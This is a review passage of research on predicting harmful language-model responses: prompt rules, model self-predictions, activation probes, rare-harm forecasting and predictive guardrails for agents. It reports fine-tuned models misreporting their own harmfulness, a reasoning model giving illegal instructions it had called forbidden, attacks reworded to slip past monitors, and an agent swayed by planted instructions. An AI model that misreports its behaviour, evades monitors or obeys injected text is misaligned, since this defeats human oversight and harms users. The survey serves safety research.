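If 90% of the answers to a request for help with a weapon would be harmful, a model that refuses the request 99% of the time has a 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 chance of responding harmfully. A model that refuses it 40% of the time has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 chance. A prompt classifier would rate an ordinary question about medicines as harmless, but a chatbot that never refuses such questions and gives dangerous advice on 5% of them is more likely to respond harmfully to them than the first model is to the weapon request.

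Models can differ widely in how often they respond harmfully to the same prompts. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) sent 550 dangerous questions from the CatQA dataset to two models of similar size and had three judge models rate the responses. All three judges agreed that 256 of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were harmful, compared with only nine of Qwen3-8B's. Flagging all 550 questions would be a reasonable way to classify the prompts, but it would predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour very poorly, since only 46 of its responses were rated harmful by any judge.

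A model may also respond unsafely to a prompt that it can recognise as harmful. On about 5% of the harmful queries in *Prefix Probing* (2025), the model classified the query as harmful but still gave a toxic response when asked to answer it.

### Predictions from the prompt alone

The simplest predictor in this group is the set of rules in Enmo Safety, software that adds protections around a language model without retraining it. The rules search a prompt for text patterns associated with attacks, harmful topics and harmful intent, and combine the matches into a risk score from 0 to 4. They also recognise some harmless phrases that look dangerous, such as "kill a process". Khan and colleagues checked the rules on six public benchmarks, with 225 attack prompts and 75 benign ones in the main test.

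The rules flagged 38.7% of the attack prompts and 5.3% of the benign ones. A publicly available classifier for hidden instructions flagged 19.1% of the attacks, although it outperformed the rules at the task it was built for. The rules therefore have some value as a prompt classifier. To test whether they also predicted behaviour, the researchers compared flagged and missed attack prompts for six subject models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. The rates of unsafe responses were similar, with p-values from 0.30 to 1.0.

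This is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems. Each subject gave only 2 to 16 unsafe responses to the 225 attacks when the main version of the software was running. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave two, and even if the rules had flagged both prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.15. The software also added safety guidance to the prompts it flagged. If the guidance worked, it would have lowered the unsafe rate among flagged prompts and hidden a real difference. The study found no evidence that the rules can predict which prompts a subject will fail on, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

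Another approach is to ask the subject model itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples also makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. They produced six such models by training Qwen 2.5 32B on data such as insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each model answered 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful).

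Each model predicted the rating of its answer either before writing it (the blind condition) or after being shown it (the shown condition). All the models, including the original Qwen, predicted ratings that were too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones. Seeing the answer helped only modestly. The fine-tuned models made the same kind of error when they rated other models' answers, which suggests that they had trouble both judging harm and anticipating what they would write.

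The errors don't show how well the models could rank their own answers by harmfulness. A model would produce the same pattern if it predicted 3 every time or if it ranked its answers perfectly but avoided extreme ratings. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the pattern from regression to the mean, the tendency of imperfect predictions to fall closer to the average than the outcomes do.

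Other tests in the study give a stronger reason to distrust self-reports. The researchers asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of a well-behaved AI system or of a harmful one. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the well-behaved one, even though at least one of their ten answers was harmful for 65% to 97% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split after the same training. An operator who relied on these self-reports would have judged half of the harmful models safe.

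*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports much better self-predictions from ordinary models, but on an easier question. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with three wordings of each. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

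Many of these predictions were easy because even the requests designed to be borderline drew a refusal only 0.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Much of that drop was unavoidable. If a model refuses one of three wordings, a predictor that cannot identify which one can be right at most two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on 66% to 69% of these requests, so its main problem was inconsistent behaviour rather than poor self-knowledge.

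The direction of the errors matters more for safety. Sonnet 4 made 63 mistakes in 900 predictions, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then complied. An operator who trusted those predictions would have let the requests through. Confidence ratings helped for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating for 85% of the requests and was right about 98.3% of those. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at the same rating.

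Predicting refusal also covers only the first factor in the formula above. A model can correctly predict that it will answer a question about medicines without predicting whether the answer will be dangerous. Gondil tested models with their normal safety training, while the models in the misalignment study had lost much of theirs, so self-prediction may work best in the models that need the least oversight.

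### Predictions from the beginning of a response

Reasoning models write out steps before answering, and a predictor can use these steps as input before any harmful answer exists. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Further training in mathematics and science had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The prompts came from three benchmarks of harmful requests, and each benchmark's own judge model labelled the final responses safe or unsafe.

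The text of the reasoning was a poor predictor of whether the response would be safe. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave detailed instructions. Chan and colleagues therefore also trained an activation probe. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, compressed them to 50 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the response's safety.

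The table shows results on prompts from one benchmark that the probe had not trained on. F1 combines precision (the share of responses predicted to be safe that are safe) and recall (the share of safe responses that the predictor labels safe) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here multiplied by 100. The random baseline predicts "safe" as often as safe responses occur in the training data.

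| Subject | Random baseline | Best text monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, a classifier trained on the reasoning text, and the benchmark's own judge applied to the reasoning. The probe had the highest F1 for every subject, but F1 depends on the threshold chosen for each method. The probe was clearly ahead for only two of the five subjects on the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. The best text monitor was level with the probe for s1.1-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and ahead of it for R1-Distill-Llama-8B (61.1 against 54.2).

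In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students in computer science. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. In interviews, they said they relied on cues unrelated to safety, such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying the training examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

The probe could also make predictions before the reasoning was complete. For s1-7B models, F1 rose steadily from about 50 when the probe was given none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 when it was given all of it. Given 30 to 40 sentences, a probe could predict the response that would follow 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. Probes trained on complete reasoning predicted these later responses better than probes trained specifically for that task, which suggests that whether a model would comply was often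 determined early.

A probe trained on one model cannot be used on another, because the same position in a list of activations represents something different in each model. Chan and colleagues show that their method works for several models and benchmarks, but each new model needs its own labelled responses and its own probe. This takes little work, since 50 to 100 training examples were enough for useful predictions.

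ForeSight makes its prediction after a single generated token. In each layer of the subject, it selects the activations that best separate harmful from harmless responses, then averages those that rise and fall together. A small neural network turns these averages into a probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method reduced 92,160 activations to 648 numbers, which gave better predictions than the full set.

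Wang and colleagues compared ForeSight with nine other methods on five datasets, including general language models and safety filters that received the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 scores appear to average one score for harmful responses and one for harmless ones, so random guessing would score roughly 50 or a little less.

| Dataset | ForeSight | Best other method | ForeSight trained on this dataset, tested on the other four |
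|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 70.0 | 59.3 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 70.5 | 49.4 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 74.1 | 52.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 69.1 | 41.9 |

ForeSight performed best on four of the five datasets, but its average F1 fell from 73 on familiar datasets to 52 on unfamiliar ones, which is close to chance. The drop was smaller for Qwen3-8B, from 77 to 63.

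The Qwen3-8B results are less reliable than they look, because that model rarely gave harmful responses. On HarmEval, ForeSight had an average F1 of 83.1, and the best other method had 56.6. The reported scores match a test set of 94 responses with exactly one harmful response. On that set, a predictor that labelled every response safe would be right 93 times and have an average F1 of 49.7, which is what one of the other methods scored. Catching the one harmful response and raising one false alarm would give ForeSight's 83.1.

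The researchers also made the task easier by keeping only responses on which all three judges agreed. This removed about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's responses, probably the most ambiguous ones. On the omitted responses, ForeSight's scores were only loosely related to the number of judges who had voted "harmful" (the average rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of its errors came from confusing prompt risk with subject risk. For example, it predicted harm when a prompt was dangerous but the subject answered safely. It also missed harmful answers that included warnings and disclaimers.

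Predicting harm this early leaves time to change the response. In a small trial, the researchers took 25 prompts that Llama-3.1-8B had answered harmfully and resampled the first token until ForeSight predicted a low risk. This produced a low-risk start for 21 of them, and 17 of the final responses were safe. The researchers did not compare this method with random resampling, which might also have made some of the responses safe.

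### Activation probes in deployment

Google has put activation probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running a second language model on every conversation could double an operator's costs, but a probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes.

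The labels describe the prompts, not Gemini's responses. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the attack prompts, along with harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. The table compares three probes with Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
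|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Standard attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The probes were trained on short prompts, and the older designs failed almost completely when an attack was hidden in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result. The new probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

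The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and users resent needless refusals. It therefore makes all the classifiers look better at catching attacks than they are. The selected probe, for example, has a weighted error of 2.64% but misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns.

Combining the two kinds of classifier gave the best results. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

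Probes can fail on new data for reasons other than length. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify combinations of images and text as benign, openly toxic or implicitly toxic. For the model LlavaGuard, accuracy was 91.3% when the data was split at random but 33.4%, about chance for three classes, when whole groups of examples were kept out of training. A probe that used only what the combination of image and text added beyond each alone kept its accuracy at 98%. The ordinary probe didn't lose accuracy on a second model, Qwen3.5, but it gave almost the same answers when the researchers removed the images.

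Park and colleagues also found that a harmful signal that can be detected can't always be removed. In Qwen3.5, changes to the activations either left the signal largely in place or disrupted the model's handling of harmless inputs. A similar experiment with ForeSight had modest success. Changing the activations in the direction the method had learned reduced harmful responses from 79% to 70%, but a random change reduced them to 74%.

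### How close these predictors come to assessors

A safety assessor, in the strict sense, is a separate model trained on the subject model's past responses to predict harm before the subject produces any output. None of these predictors, as the studies mainly used them, fits that definition.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Separate model trained on the subject's responses? | Before any output? |
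|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tested by Khan and colleagues | whether the prompt is dangerous | no | yes |
| Self-ratings studied by Weckauff and colleagues | how harmful the response will be | no | yes, in the blind condition |
| Self-predictions studied by Gondil | whether the subject will refuse | no | yes |
| Reasoning probe of Chan and colleagues | whether the response will be safe | yes | no, except with none of the reasoning |
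| ForeSight, from Wang and colleagues | whether the response will be harmful | yes | no, after one token |
| Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues | whether the prompt is dangerous | no | yes |

The Gemini probes read the subject's activations, but they are not assessors because they learn from labels on prompts. Probes for a safe model and an unsafe one would therefore learn to give the same answers. The reasoning probe and ForeSight are much closer to assessors, since they learn what a particular subject did. They depart from the definition mainly because they need the subject to start its output.

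The reasoning probe meets the definition when it makes its prediction before the reasoning begins. Its F1 of about 50 in that condition is the closest result in these studies to a score for a true safety assessor, and it comes from small models with weakened safety training. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would train one predictor on safety records from many models and then test how well it predicts which of them would respond harmfully to a new prompt.

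### Adversarial inputs

An assessor for ordinary errors can usually assume that users are not trying to fool it, but a safety assessor will face some users who keep changing a prompt until one version gets through. Suppose a safety assessor catches 95% of attacks in a test. If an attacker tries 50 versions of a prompt and the assessor's mistakes are independent, there is a 92% chance that it will miss at least one. Real mistakes are not independent, and the subject may still refuse, but a detection rate measured on a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to performance against a persistent attacker.

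Simple changes to how the attack prompts were written cut the share that Enmo Safety's rules flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%. An updated version that undoes such changes before applying the rules flagged 45.8%, but this step did not measurably improve safety beyond the effect of another change made at the same time. The selected Gemini probe missed 42% of attacks that the researchers had rewritten to avoid detection, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

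A predictor that misses an attack can be worse than no predictor if the system treats the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. When Enmo Safety's rules found nothing suspicious, the software sent the subject model a message saying that no harm had been detected and that the model should complete the task. This message raised the share of disguised requests for harmful actions that Claude Haiku 5.5 carried out from 0% to 16%, and the share that MAI Code 1.1 Flash carried out from 12% to 28%. There were only 25 such tasks, so each increase represents four tasks. Rewording the message so that it no longer implied the request was safe lowered the shares to 0% and 8%.

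One response to this problem is to make predictors report how uncertain they are. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) announced £300,000 for research on probes that give a range of scores rather than a single score. The researchers aim to guarantee that the range contains the true score with a chosen probability, even for inputs designed to deceive the probe. If a probe estimated the risk of harm at between 2% and 60%, an operator would know not to treat the prompt as safe.

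## Rare harms and forecasts at deployment scale

Most tests of safety predictors include many dangerous prompts, so unsafe responses are fairly common in these tests, but they may be extremely rare in ordinary traffic. This rarity makes a warning about any one prompt less trustworthy and gives an assessor few unsafe examples to learn from. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much harm to expect from a whole deployment instead.

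### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical chatbot receives a million prompts, 100 of which lead to unsafe responses. Its assessor flags 90% of the unsafe cases (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Unsafe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about one in 112. This share is the assessor's precision. For recall R, false-alarm rate F and a share π of unsafe cases,

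precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If each alarm takes a reviewer three minutes, the reviewers spend 504 hours, or 5.6 hours for each unsafe case they find. They may also start to ignore the alarms, an effect that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) calls alarm fatigue.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. In Google's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts, and even that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms per million prompts. The problem predates language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

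The usual measures, accuracy and AUROC, can hide all this. The assessor in the example is 99.0% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. The example assessor's AUROC is 0.945 even if it only answers yes or no, and AUROC doesn't change with the share of unsafe cases. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, an average of 1% of the harmless prompts, or about 10,000 here, would rank above an unsafe one.

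Precision is just as misleading when the test set has an unrealistic share of unsafe cases. The same assessor would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that was half unsafe. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions before they happen, recalculates precision as if 8% of cases were unsafe. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unsafe cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. The assessor would pass with a precision of 89%, but if only one case in 10,000 were unsafe, almost all its alarms would be false.

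*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that detects harmful text, also uses the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for recall and false alarms, because a small test can produce no false alarms by luck.

An alarm with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful. Reviewers would need 5.6 hours to find one unsafe case among the flagged prompts, compared with 500 hours if they picked prompts at random. The alarm is too imprecise to justify refusing a request, but it can reasonably trigger a more thorough automatic check. If a second check had the same recall and false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first, 181 alarms would remain, of which 81 would be correct. In practice the two checks would probably share some mistakes, since a harmless prompt that sets off one may well set off the other.

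### Too few failures to learn from

If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, 1,000 ordinary prompts will usually produce no unsafe responses, and collecting 100 unsafe examples would take about a million labelled responses. The worst outcomes may be rarer still. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure on one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably miss it, while a deployment with ten billion would produce about a hundred failures. A count of zero also can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

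Developers can collect more failures by red-teaming, which is deliberately searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that this changes the mix of prompts, so the results show how a model fails but not how likely those failures are. An assessor trained on these results will overestimate risk in ordinary use. If half its training examples were unsafe, a prediction of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a real rate of one in 10,000, those odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, which gives a probability of 0.09%. This correction still assumes that the red team's prompts resemble the ones that cause harm in real use.

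The scores in the evaluation records can also understate risk, because they usually come from a single response to each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

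Some of this increase may come from the judge model's false alarms, which add up over 10,000 responses. A record of one safe response is the same whether the risk is one in 1,000 or practically zero.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the lack of failures by measuring how close each query comes to causing one. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A researcher can estimate p by sampling many responses. A proxy, the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, needs much less compute because it takes a single pass through the model.

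Most of the danger lies in the queries with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the value that one query in n reaches or exceeds. An evaluation with 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but a developer who expects 100,000 queries needs Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight-line relationship among the highest scores:

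log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then set S(ψ) to 1/n to get ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives Q(n).

In terms of the original probabilities, the straight line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies log Q(n) by the same factor. In this made-up example, the logarithm goes from −3 to −2 between the two measured values, so the factor is 2/3. (For simplicity, the line passes through two points instead of ten.)

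| n | log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −2 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 0.046 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 0.13 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.59 | 0.26 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues derive three forecasts from this line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they predict to be Q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen threshold, so in the example one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.13. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets a single response:

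1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

To estimate aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment of n queries by drawing an elicitation probability at random for each one. The common probabilities come from the evaluation and the rarest from the fitted line. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

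### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all now long out of date.

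When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. A forecast of 1% meets this standard if the true value is between 0.1% and 10%. Across all sizes of evaluation and deployment, 72% of the worst-query forecasts met this standard, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, was typically off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

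Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, and the paper's plots extend down to 10⁻⁴⁰. At probabilities that low, an error of a factor of 50 has no practical consequences. In a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and checked for a keyword from the correct instructions. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest value in the evaluation would also be the highest in deployment. But the deployments in this test had at most 10,000 queries, and a keyword can appear in a response that gives no usable instructions.

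The forecasts can also help red teams allocate their effort. Jones and colleagues imagined a red team choosing between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its attack queries. Sonnet's queries were often better, but the same money would buy 10 to 100 times as many from Haiku. From a small sample of each model's queries, the researchers forecast which model would find the more effective attack for a given budget. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. The gain is modest, but the sample takes little effort to collect. Accuracy was 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, where a wrong choice would matter most, though the paper gives no baseline for those cases.

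### Where the forecasts break down

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the evaluation queries, and that the straight line fitted to ten points continues beyond them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, far short of the billions of queries that motivate the work.

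Schwarzer and Niekum examine how the line can fail. With only ten points, chance alone makes the forecast slightly too high on average. If the highest scores curve away from the line, the forecast can err in either direction. The most dangerous case is a rare kind of query that the evaluation misses entirely, so that the fitted line carries no information about it. In one of their experiments, unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, an evaluation with 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

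Real prompts can cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for every model. Forecasts of some other scores on WildChat were too high, so an operator can't correct the errors with a fixed safety margin.

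Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the experiment with rare attacks, which tried to extract a secret password, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. But the training needs a constraint, because a model can otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a constraint, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

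Angell and colleagues improve the measurements that go into the forecast. They alter the subject's activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as 0.001 of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so researchers no longer have to rely on the probability of one exact sentence. The technique requires access to the model's weights.

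The same study shows that the risk of a harmful response can depend heavily on a question's wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. The researchers also predicted the worst-case risk among unseen queries accurately. This was an easy test because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, and because they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question would have appeared in both sets.

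Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's responses. It moves towards worse behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of each stage. For example, three stages that each keep the worst tenth of cases reach a one-in-1,000 event. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long responses. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

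The best evidence on real use comes from a method that doesn't extrapolate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predictions with actual traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For that model, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous release, although they were usually better where rates had changed substantially. OpenAI also says that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than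 one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss the failures that Jones and colleagues want to forecast.

### Warnings and forecasts

A forecast of total risk can help a developer decide whether to release a model, how many reviewers to hire and which failures to fix first, but not which prompts to block. An assessor can flag individual prompts, but an operator needs to know how common unsafe outcomes are to judge how seriously to take each warning. If their frequency rises from one in 10,000 prompts to one in 1,000, the example assessor's precision rises from 0.9% to 8.3%.

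In principle, an assessor could supply both. If its predictions were well calibrated, adding up the predicted probabilities for all million prompts would give the expected number of unsafe responses. But the total depends mostly on the tiny probabilities it assigns to ordinary prompts. If it gave each of them a 0.1% chance of harm when the true chance was 0.01%, it would predict 1,000 unsafe responses instead of 100. Checking calibration at that level would again take very many labelled responses.

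A forecast should also cover the deployed system with the assessor in place. If the operator blocks every flagged prompt, ten unsafe responses per million still get through, or 10,000 per billion. The misses may be concentrated in a kind of prompt missing from both the assessor's training data and the forecaster's evaluation set, in which case the assessor and the forecast would fail together.

Training assessors on elicitation probabilities could improve them. When an assessor is trained on single responses, almost all of its labels are "safe". An assessor trained on estimates of p could distinguish a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk, even where every ordinary response had been safe. Importance sampling might make this practical. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, though they used the estimates to evaluate models,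 not to train an assessor.

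## Returning predictions to an agent while it works

An AI agent usually takes many steps to complete a task, so a predictor can warn it before a harmful step and let it try something else. Rejecting a single prompt doesn't give the model that chance. But the warning helps only if the agent then acts differently, and agents often don't, even when the prediction is accurate.

### The correction loop

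*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* illustrates the loop with an agent that has to publish a report. The agent's draft contains personal identifiers, which the rules prohibit, although they allow aggregate figures. When the agent proposes to publish the draft, a predictor forecasts that this would disclose personal data, names the relevant rule and recommends removing the identifiers. The agent edits the draft and proposes to publish the new version, which the predictor also checks.

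The prediction is

r̂ = W(x, a, P; h)

where x is the task so far, a the proposed action, P the safety rules and h how many actions ahead the predictor looks. W is a world model, meaning a model that predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. The result r̂ contains a risk judgment, the rules at stake and an explanation.

With optional advice, the agent A chooses its next action as a′ = A(x, a, r̂) and may still publish the original draft. With an enforced check, a gate G(r̂) determines whether the action goes ahead. If the gate blocks the draft, the agent receives the feedback and must propose another action, which also goes through the gate.

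Many guardrails (software that checks an agent's actions) assess only whether the current action looks safe. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one that allows an action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. It also gives a short explanation that the agent can use to revise its action. A predictive guardrail also predicts later consequences. For example, an agent setting up a programming project might change the computer's main Python version, which would let the project run but break other programs that depend on the old version.

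### SafePred

The Python example comes from *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model first turns safety documents into a list of rules. For each action the agent proposes, a language model acting as the world model receives those rules, the task, the agent's plan, the screen contents and up to seven recent steps. It predicts how the action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task, and lists any rules the action would break.

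A formula converts the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation with a suggested alternative and revises its overall plan. In one case, an agent had to indent some lines of code, but the screen contained a planted instruction to stop work immediately. The agent was about to give up. SafePred gave this a risk score of 0.8 and returned instructions to ignore the planted text, select the lines and press Tab.

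Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm covers both planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour, while WASP covers only planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that checks actions without predicting their consequences.

| Protection | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
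|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred scored best on every measure, but the evidence that its long-term predictions helped is weak. The paper lists 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks and reports a 35% completion rate on them. That is the rate for all of OS-Harm, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%. Subtracting the short-term results from the total suggests that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, 10 without protection and 3 with HarmonyGuard. It followed the rules on all 44 with SafePred and on 41 without protection. When the researchers removed the long-term predictions, both figures fell to the same levels as without protection.

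SafePred was only slightly better than HarmonyGuard at recognising unsafe actions, labelling 90.6% of actions correctly on recorded WASP runs, compared with 89.5%. Its much larger lead in completed tasks may therefore come mostly from the guidance it gives the agent. With SafePred, the average OS-Harm task took about three times as long and used about 248,000 tokens instead of 133,000.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results for SafePred. On four other benchmarks, SafePred flagged only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs and took between 7 and 19 seconds per check. However, Lin and colleagues were comparing it with their own guardrail, and these benchmarks mostly involve agents that call software tools rather than use a screen.

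### Optional advice and enforced checks

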